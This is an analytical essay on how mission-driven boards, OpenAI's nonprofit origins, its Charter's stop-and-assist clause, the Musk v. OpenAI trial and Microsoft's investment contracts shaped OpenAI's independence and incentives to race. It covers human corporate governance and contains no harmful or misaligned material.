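In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's pushed through an announcement that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. They objected to sales in the West Bank, and Israeli law did not allow the licensee to stop selling there while still selling in Israel. Unilever opposed the decision, but at least half a dozen American states responded by ordering their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around this time, although it had also just published disappointing results. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by giving the licensee indefinite rights to sell the ice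 cream in Israel and the territories.

The directors did win concessions by suing. Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to pay $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups, though the two sides were soon back in court over whether it had kept the agreement. Fried and Reiter count these concessions among the costs to investors, but the directors could reasonably see them as a partial success.

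In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, which imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the board's chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the new parent's code of conduct. The departed directors have challenged the changes in court. If they lose, it will show that even directors who formally answered to no one were less secure in their positions than they seemed.

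Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and defeated their own purpose. They say the same of the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Altman. They argue that guardians may do too much as well as too little, because investors cannot replace them and no pay scheme can reward them for an aim as open-ended as benefiting society.

Two cases are too few to estimate how often guardians do too much. Fried also discloses serving as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. And the boycott was an unusual use of the directors' powers. Fried and Reiter argue that it fell outside the mission in the merger documents, which covered issues such as sustainability and growth hormones in milk. An AI lab's board that stopped a dangerous release would be carrying out the core of its mission, and the harm from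 doing too little could be far worse than at an ice cream company.

The way the directors lost applies better to AI labs. They could refuse to renew a licence, but Unilever could still give the licensee the trademark rights. Engineers at an AI lab could get around a similar decision by leaving. Fried and Reiter expect that OpenAI's guardians may hesitate to stop a project if key engineers would take it to another firm or start their own. Rivals without such guardians could also take up the abandoned project without hiring anyone from OpenAI.

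Hershey and Novo Nordisk each have outside investors and a controlling body with a mission, but neither body has to choose between its mission and the company's profits in the way OpenAI's guardians might. A trust that funds a school holds about 80% of Hershey's votes. Its trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to the school, so they want much the same thing as other shareholders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four objectives. It meets one of them, providing a stable basis for the company's business and research, by keeping control. The other three involve spending money on causes such as medical research. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI's investors should not be reassured by these companies. People who want restraint should not be reassured either, because a foundation that depends on dividends has rarely had reason to give them up. Fried and Reiter think the OpenAI Foundation's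 stake could likewise make its directors less willing to sacrifice profit.

Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia avoid the conflict between mission and investors because a body with a mission controls each company and none has outside investors. A company can do this only if its revenue or donations cover its costs.

### Guardians who yield to money

The more common criticism is that guardians give in. It appears in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter of the *Harvard Law Review*'s 2025 survey of AI law. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the way public companies gradually lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because the bidder plans to make more money by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will hardly affect the outcome, feels little responsibility for the pollution, and sells.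 The board expects this, so it chooses the dirtier and more profitable strategy to keep the bidder away.

OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when the chapter appeared, with no scattered public shareholders for a bidder to approach. The chapter therefore attributes the pressure to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who hold equity and whose work or computing power the lab cannot replace. Start-ups have little cash and banks seldom lend to them, so they pay such people in shares. The prices OpenAI employees received for their shares implied that the company was worth $29 billion one year and $80 billion the next. Staff and suppliers who dislike a board's caution can bring the lab to a halt, while an ordinary shareholder can only complain or sell.

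This pressure is weaker in a nonprofit hospital. Its surgeons may want a robot, but they own no shares that would lose value if the board refuses to buy one. Studies of hospitals may therefore understate how hard it is for guardians to restrain a lab that pays its staff in equity. These studies are a better guide to OpenAI before 2019, when its employees had no equity either.

Outsiders have a hard time telling drift from overreach until something goes wrong. Ben & Jerry's two quiet decades could mean that the directors were yielding to Unilever, that Unilever was yielding to them, or that neither had yet wanted anything the other could not accept.

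*Amoral Drift* also considers how a lab might pay people without giving them a reason to push for profit. The lab could grant more shares when safety goals are met, but safety is hard to measure and easy to manipulate, and a danger may surface long after a three-year award has paid out. It could instead raise cash by selling low-interest debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone else's holdings. Buyers would be hard to find, because start-ups depend on wealthy individuals and institutions for capital, and only some of them will accept a lower return for the sake of a mission.

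## What OpenAI's founding papers and letters show

OpenAI's founders left letters about why they wanted a nonprofit and what they wanted it to achieve. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation" (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*).

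That message starts with the race and then turns to the ownership form as a way to settle who should benefit once somebody had won. In another early email, which Tech Emails lists among the exhibits from a later trial, Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for individual empowerment. Musk worried about who would control the result, and wrote in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of what he took to be its philosophy of one mind ruling the world. Giving up profit does nothing to reduce this distrust of a rival.

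The public announcement of 11 December 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), did not mention Google as a rival. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote that OpenAI would advance digital intelligence "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They wanted a "leading research institution" that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. They also promised to encourage researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world, a policy that fits poorly with wanting only to be first. In private, Musk answered "Yup" when Sutskever told him that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI.

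Musk had doubts about the nonprofit form before the launch. In November 2015, Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit whose bylaws would require the board's consent to release technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that the structure did not seem optimal and that "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", an ordinary company with a charity beside it, would probably be better.

These letters warrant some suspicion. Most became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and each side released what helped its case. Musk's lawyers, for example, quoted the line "we truly want the b-corp" (a for-profit company with a social purpose) from Brockman's private notes of 6 November 2017. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* prints a longer passage from the same day, in which Sutskever has only "some pref for b-corp" and could be content with a nonprofit. Both quotations are real but leave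 different impressions. The letters are most reliable where they embarrass the side that released them or where both sides agree, as they do about the fear of Google.

### A billion dollars pledged

Altman and Brockman originally planned to raise $100 million. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), Musk thought that figure would sound hopeless, told them to announce a $1 billion commitment, and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. In its announcement, OpenAI named nine funders who had together "committed $1 billion" and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

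OpenAI received much less than the $1 billion pledged. In December 2024, *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) put total cash donations at $137 million, about 14% of the pledge. It also listed computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses. Google was therefore helping to pay for computing at a lab whose founders wanted to beat it. Counting the credits and discounts at face value brings the total to roughly $239 million, less than a quarter of the pledge.

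*Elon Musk used to say he put 100M in* (2023) reports, based on federal tax filings, that at least one of the nine funders, the charity YC Research, gave nothing. Musk gave $38 million. TechYes' *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026) reports that Musk, testifying in 2026, conceded he had spoken of committing up to $1 billion and said he gave less because he lost faith in the mission. OpenAI put his donations at "less than $45M". Musk's lawyers claimed he had provided roughly 60% of the seed funding, as Engadget's *Elon Musk is looking for a $134 billion payout from OpenAI* reports. But $38 million is only 28% of $137 million, so the lawyers were presumably counting only the earliest donations.

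Suppliers were more generous with computing than donors were with cash. By August 2016, OpenAI had a contract with Amazon for $50 million of computing in return for a $10 million commitment. GeekWire found that Altman was then negotiating a three-year, $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft. OpenAI later reported only a small sum from Amazon, which suggests that it used little of the Amazon deal before switching to Microsoft.

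Altman testified that Musk suspended quarterly donations in 2017, which left OpenAI running "on a shoestring". In 2018 it aimed to raise $100 million and got just under $50 million, according to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. The 2017 letters make it doubtful that OpenAI would have remained a nonprofit even if the donors had given all they pledged, because by then its leaders wanted about ten times the original pledge.

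### The letters of 2017 and 2018

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas from top people mattered most, and that massive computing clusters were worth having but less important. By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his position. A large cluster had once let a lab run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single big one, so a university group could keep up with Google. New methods now let hundreds of chips work together on one experiment. He estimated that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times larger. OpenAI (2024) published these letters in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

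A month later Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a plan titled "The business of building AGI". He wrote that OpenAI needed to have the best AI results every year and to grow from 55 employees to 200 by January 2020. It should also expand from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had about 100,000. He also wrote that OpenAI should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to the chips of a start-up called Cerebras.

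Donors could afford the first step, since the extra GPUs would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. But Sutskever expected hardware spending to rise exponentially and thought OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. Ten billion dollars is about 73 times the total cash donations OpenAI later reported.

Twenty months before OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, a private letter from Sutskever, its research director, shows that he wanted OpenAI to lead the field every year and to deny rivals the best chips. At the time, OpenAI had no products and nobody had a claim on its profits. Because the letter was private and came first, it is better evidence than the announcement for the view that the drive for the frontier did not start with shareholders.

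OpenAI's founders began considering a new ownership form almost at once. On 13 July 2017 Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had "def" been right early on but might not be any longer, and that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018, and at some point become a government project. Because competition was an argument for changing the ownership form, a later finding that for-profit labs race harder could reflect labs that wanted to race becoming for-profits in order to do it.

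On 11 August, OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk called the win the "triggering event" for the next step. Over the next six weeks the founders negotiated terms for a company. Musk wanted 50–60% of the equity, the chief executive's job and, at first, clear control of the board. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose, the form OpenAI adopted eight years later.

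Brockman and Sutskever backed out on 20 September. They told Musk that the terms offered a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", when the point of OpenAI was to avoid an AGI dictatorship. They also admitted, with little reason to invent it, that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions during the negotiation, and had kept quiet about control because they thought their equity was good enough. This is the clearest sign of the profit motive in the letters, and it appeared before anyone owned a share. It affected how closely they examined Musk's terms, but they did not say that it made them want to build AI faster.

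Musk ended the talks the same day and refused to fund OpenAI further unless the others firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote back, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" According to OpenAI, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman paid for salaries and operations while Musk withheld money.

On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that he could see only two ways to avoid it, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work. Brockman preferred to expand OpenAI, from 100 people at the end of 2018 to 900 at the end of 2020. He had also learned from talking to possible backers that the same people had an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments". If that was right, the nonprofit form was costing OpenAI money even among its sympathisers.

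The same letter contains the strongest case for restraint in the collection. Brockman wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. He evidently thought this was compatible with growing ninefold in two years.

In early February Musk forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow", and called the idea exactly right. According to OpenAI, the offer included an immediate budget of $1 billion. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk said goodbye to them on 20 February. On 26 December 2018 he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

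OpenAI now says that everyone understood in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year. But in the letters it released, Sutskever's $10 billion was a total for hardware, and the demand for billions every year comes from Musk's email at the end of 2018. Nine days before that email, Altman had told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". Altman may have made the finances sound better than they were because he was writing to a former donor. If the estimate was honest, though, OpenAI gave up its pure nonprofit form three months later to grow faster than its donors could afford, not to avoid closing.

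### The Charter and its promise to stop

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). In it, OpenAI declares that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. OpenAI expected to need substantial resources and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and backers. It would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build beneficial AGI.

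The OpenAI Charter expresses concern that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore commits OpenAI to stop competing with a rival project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it, but only if the rival is "value-aligned" and safety-conscious. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

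The promise applies only when OpenAI is behind, which is sensible because in the Armstrong model of a two-team race, a follower's restraint lets the leader be careful. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival shared its values, whether the rival was careful enough, and whether the odds had passed 50%. It would never have to consider these questions if it thought it was ahead, and it could always answer no if it distrusted the leader. The founders' first letters were about stopping a leader they distrusted, so the promise would probably never have led them to help Google.

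OpenAI also argued in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Together, the two passages commit OpenAI to compete until someone trustworthy is about to win, and then to stop.

OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the clause. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, seems to have fought hardest for it. According to a New Yorker article quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Amodei put the clause at the top of a ranked list of safety demands in 2019. Altman agreed, but Amodei then discovered that Microsoft's investment deal let it block any merger. Tech Brew, summarising the same article, describes this as a veto over the clause. OpenAI could presumably still have stopped competing without merging, though handing its resources to another lab would have been harder.

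The clause formally survived the 2025 restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new public benefit corporation to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission, and a lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". However, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and argues that it would have to be there to be legally binding.

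In April 2026 OpenAI issued a new set of principles, which don't mention stepping aside for anyone, as Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) points out. Altman (2026) comes closest in *Our principles*, where he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the Charter's promise in that it could apply whether OpenAI is ahead or behind, but it specifies no trigger and includes no commitment to stop competing. OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter when it issued the new principles.

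Not For Private Gain (2026) responded in September by asking OpenAI to confirm that it still holds to the clause and to describe how it has prepared to use it. Asking for a plan is a milder demand than asking OpenAI to stop now for a particular competitor. The group includes a former employee who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018.

### How the capped-profit company worked

OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019, and negotiated each investor's cap in advance. The first-round cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the returns came to $300 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it came to $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would receive the $500 million above the cap.

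The first round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could collect more than $10 billion in total before they all reached their caps. In 2019, OpenAI estimated that building AGI would also cost about $10 billion. The cap was a serious promise only for someone who expected AGI to be worth far more than $10 billion, as OpenAI's founders did.

Investors and employees also had to sign agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. OpenAI put this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork, so nobody who signed could fairly claim not to have known. A draft reply to Musk from October 2022, among the messages OpenAI released, says the structure also let the board cancel all equity if safety required it. These terms gave the nonprofit strong rights on paper.

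Besides money for computing, OpenAI wanted to offer staff equity, as start-ups do. Brockman had told Musk the year before that OpenAI lost people "pretty much only on comp" (pay). The new form addressed this by giving researchers a personal stake in the company's value.

OpenAI also made a forecast in the announcement that turned out wrong. It wrote that its day-to-day work was not changing, and that it could create the most value by developing new technology and "not commercial products". It hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. Microsoft then invested $1 billion. By 2020, according to OpenAI's later account, it had to show that its technology could generate revenue before AGI in order to raise more capital, "so we built our first product".

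This sequence supports the capital explanation of racing better than anything in the earlier letters. OpenAI was already trying to reach the frontier as a nonprofit, and taking investors' money then gave it a reason to sell things along the way. But OpenAI gave this account in December 2024, when it was arguing that investors needed "conventional equity" and that it should drop the capped structure, so it had an interest in making each earlier concession to investors look unavoidable.

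### Changes to the mission wording

American nonprofits describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they should keep their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax filing | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Aims to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; wants to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly |
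| 2018 | Drops the sentence about working in a larger community and sharing plans |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | Now aims to build general-purpose AI, and to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself |
| 2022 | Adds that the AI should "safely" benefit humanity |
| 2024 | Cuts everything except a sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

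*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) emphasises the loss of the word "safely". (Willison's record has six versions, and therefore five changes.) OpenAI did remove the word, but had added it only in the 2022 filing, although earlier versions mentioned safe AI. The final version of the statement also nearly repeats a sentence from OpenAI's earlier Charter, where it appeared next to a whole section on long-term safety.

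The 2021 change may matter more for racing. OpenAI's stated mission went from helping the world build safe AI to building it itself, so another lab's success would no longer be enough to fulfill it. Even so, the filings are a poor guide to OpenAI's conduct. In 2023, four years after it started taking investors' money, OpenAI still told the tax authority that it was unconstrained by a need for financial return.

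OpenAI's founding announcement has changed too. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted its call, the day after publication, for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) has "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", without "safely".

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued over OpenAI's move away from the nonprofit form. Two of his claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, reached the jury. He argued that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had taken gifts meant for a charity and used them to make themselves rich. He sought between $79 billion and $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft in what the lawsuit called wrongful gains.

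At the trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, each side blamed the other for OpenAI's change of form. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had shifted to making money behind his back. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had left it short of cash. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes a visibly irritated Musk being asked whether the promised support had ever come. Altman's testimony about the missed fundraising target fits that defence. The shortfall explains why OpenAI needed new money in 2018, but the sums it wanted dated from Sutskever's plan of July 2017, before the talks with Musk broke down.

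On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found against Musk, deciding only that he had sued too late. He had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

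Because the claims failed on timing, the jury did not have to decide whether Microsoft had helped with a breach. The jury also did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" after trying to hire away its employees for a rival business, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains. The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI had to change its form to pursue its mission, as it argues, or whether the change betrayed the donors, as Musk argues.

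Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. An appeal would be difficult because when Musk learned of the plans is a question of fact, and higher courts are reluctant to reopen such questions. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, and Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot.

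## How Microsoft's contracts limited OpenAI's independence

Musk's lawsuit failed, but it made public most of the terms of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Between 2019 and 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $13 billion, about 95 times the cash OpenAI says it received from donors. The contracts show what the nonprofit gave up in return, but they don't fully show Microsoft's influence, because a lab will often try to please a supplier it cannot replace, even when the contract doesn't require it.

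Microsoft was slow to back OpenAI. In 2017 Musk and Altman asked it for 10,000 servers to train the Dota 2 software, and a Microsoft cloud executive told Satya Nadella, the chief executive, that the cost made the idea "a non-starter". OpenAI went to Google instead. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". According to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, Google's progress helped change Scott's mind. In June 2019 Scott wrote that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, saying it was a good explanation of why he wanted the deal. Fear of Google had been one reason OpenAI's founders started a nonprofit, and it also helped persuade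 Microsoft, a for-profit company, to fund OpenAI.

### What Microsoft received

The terms of the three main investments come from FindLaw's copy of *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling in which Judge Gonzalez Rogers sent most of the case to trial. Microsoft and OpenAI announced the later terms.

| Date | Investment | Most that Microsoft could receive | Cloud computing | Licence |
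|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Microsoft builds a supercomputer and is the only supplier | Sole right to commercialise one model for a year |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Microsoft builds more capacity | Wider commercial rights |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | Microsoft builds more capacity | Wider rights again |
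| October 2025 | Existing claims become a stake of about 27% | No limit | OpenAI may buy elsewhere but promises to buy $250 billion more from Microsoft | Models and products until 2032 |
| April 2026 | None | No limit on the stake | OpenAI may sell through any cloud, but its products normally reach Microsoft's first | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |

Microsoft also invested $750 million in late 2024. Neither the judge's order nor the companies' announcements of 2025 and 2026 divide any of these sums into cash and cloud credit. The split matters less because, while OpenAI could buy cloud computing only from Microsoft, whatever it spent on computing went back to Microsoft either way. OpenAI needed cash mainly for salaries and other expenses that cloud credit could not cover.

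In 2019, Hood expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it computing than from any capped return. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, said in testimony recorded before the trial that Microsoft's revenue from the relationship had totaled roughly $9.5 billion (Quartz, 2026). That revenue has grown quickly, and Microsoft booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). That is nearly twice its $13 billion investment, before subtracting the high cost of supplying the computing.

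For a time, OpenAI and Microsoft each paid the other a share of revenue. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* notes that OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue. Microsoft paid OpenAI 20% of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service, according to reporting by The Information that The Decoder summarises.

The caps on Microsoft's profits were generous, allowing a return of 20 times the first investment and six times each of the next two, or $92 billion in total. Hood wrote of the 2019 cap, "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". The 20% annual increase weakened the limit further, since it would double the cap in less than four years. Nadella defended the terms at the trial in May 2026, telling Musk's lawyer that the return could have been zero or negative. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early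 OpenAI Investment* (2026) quotes his testimony that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk".

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, examined what the 2023 terms left for the nonprofit. OpenAI would have had to earn $275 billion to pay every capped claim in full. Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that the nonprofit's own capped claim was $6.08 billion, about 2% of the total. The nonprofit would also receive whatever remained after that, so most of what it could hope to gain depended on profits beyond $275 billion, a threshold that rose with the annual increases.

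The first contract also barred OpenAI from releasing a model as open source during the year Microsoft held exclusive rights to it. When Microsoft took an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3 in 2020, Musk complained that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Altman replied by text that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get them "with the least compromise". Techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* also records Altman's assurance that OpenAI remained free to release its own work, including by selling access to GPT-3.

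### A veto without a board seat

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. "Zero voting rights," Wetter testified. "We have no role, to be super clear."

Microsoft could veto what the 2019 partnership agreement called "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to its partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. This is presumably the power that Amodei discovered in 2019, which could have blocked a merger under the stop-and-assist clause.

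The veto mattered when OpenAI wanted to change its ownership form, though it did not cover research or releases. In 2025 a financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing its restructuring by the end of the year. Wetter testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered the change to a public benefit corporation. Microsoft could therefore have delayed both the financing and the restructuring, and it negotiated its stake with that leverage.

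Microsoft had more influence over OpenAI's timetable whenever OpenAI wanted another investment. In February 2021, while negotiating for the $2 billion, Altman told Microsoft's team that he hoped "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The following year, Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott considered the target necessary to justify an investment of up to $10 billion, and Murati testified that he gave her the same reason. OpenAI expanded its sales effort in response to the target. Murati's account of what Microsoft wanted is second-hand, but she wrote her notes at the time, before either company had gone to court over the matter.

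This is good evidence that Microsoft's money pushed OpenAI to sell more and sooner. It is weaker evidence about the pace of research, because Sutskever's plan to have the best results every year predates Microsoft's first investment by two years.

### The AGI clause

One term of the 2019 contract was meant to deny Microsoft access to the most powerful technology. Microsoft's licence covered only what OpenAI built before reaching AGI. The contract used essentially the Charter's test for AGI, a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. OpenAI's board alone would decide when OpenAI had reached that point, and declaring it would have cut Microsoft off from later models.

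On paper, this was a large concession by an investor, because the board could end Microsoft's access to new technology by making a judgement about that technology. But the clause gave OpenAI no protection while it was still approaching AGI, which is when the Charter expected competition to displace safety work. It may even have encouraged speed, because reaching AGI would release OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft. The definition was also open to dispute, since "most economically valuable work" could mean most tasks or most of what employers pay for, and a system might meet one reading years before the other.

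The Information later reported that AGI also had to be capable of generating the maximum returns owed to early investors, around $100 billion or more. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If the report is right, the board could no longer invoke the clause to withhold a system from investors on the strength of its abilities alone. A system that could do most human jobs might still fail the test because nobody could show that it would earn enough. The published 2019 definition contains no such condition, so this part of the history rests on The Information's reporting.

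Accounts of what Microsoft would lose also conflict. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued at trial that the 2023 agreement already included AGI in Microsoft's rights, and The Information's source said that Microsoft would receive anything OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. But Microsoft (2025) said in announcing the October 2025 terms that its rights "now include models post-AGI", which implies that they had not before. The announcement deserves more weight than a lawyer's summary or an unnamed source, but the 2023 terms may have contained exceptions that the announcement omitted.

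Until that renegotiation, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). From October 2025, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration. The announcement did not specify who would choose the experts or what evidence they would need. If the panel confirmed AGI, the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights would end. So would Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products until 2032 whatever the panel decided, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not define.

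OpenAI's board could thus no longer end payments to Microsoft on its own judgement, or keep an AGI from Microsoft even if the panel agreed that OpenAI had built one. The panel did make a self-serving declaration harder. The board was hardly neutral, because its company stood to save billions by declaring AGI, although Microsoft had known that when it signed.

The same agreement that gave OpenAI more freedom from Microsoft, its largest investor, also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI itself, alone or with other partners. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* pointed out that this made Microsoft a new entrant in the race. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before anyone had declared it, Microsoft had to observe limits on computing power, but the companies set those limits well above what the leading models of the time required.

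The panel never had to rule. In February 2026 the companies said that their definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Two months later Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue-share payments, up to a fixed total, would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this wording that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Techyes reported that the companies had ended it. Under the current terms, declaring AGI would not change the payments or the licence.

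### What a year's delay would have cost

The contract terms described in the judge's summary and the companies' announcements did not set release dates or give Microsoft a vote on releases. OpenAI's board could therefore have held back a finished model for a year of further testing, but the contracts would have affected how much the delay cost and who paid for it.

If OpenAI had delayed a model for a year and missed a hypothetical $5 billion in revenue, a 20% revenue share would have meant that OpenAI lost $4 billion and Microsoft lost $1 billion. The revenue share therefore reduced OpenAI's own loss from waiting. It affected racing indirectly, by giving Microsoft a reason to object to the delay.

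The rising profit cap discouraged delay more directly. If waiting had postponed Microsoft's payout by a year after the increases began in January 2025, the $60 billion cap would have grown by at least $12 billion. The nonprofit, which was responsible for caution, would have received that much less, provided that OpenAI eventually earned enough to pay its investors in full. This pressure ended in October 2025, when Microsoft exchanged its capped claims for stock.

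Microsoft's licence would have made the delay less effective as well as more expensive. Microsoft could have kept selling OpenAI's earlier models and won customers who were tired of waiting. Under the October 2025 terms, its research rights also extended to models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. A board decision to withhold a model from the public would therefore not necessarily have kept it from Microsoft, though it is unclear from the announcement whether Microsoft could have released such a model itself.

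Before 2025, computing supply was probably the most serious of these pressures. With less revenue, OpenAI would have needed more outside money for its next training run, and it could not buy computing from another cloud provider. Microsoft could have declined to invest again, but that would have hurt Microsoft too. Nadella testified that the company could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. In an April 2022 email, he had worried that Microsoft might become the next IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Because each company needed the other, a complete break was unlikely and quieter forms of pressure were more useful.

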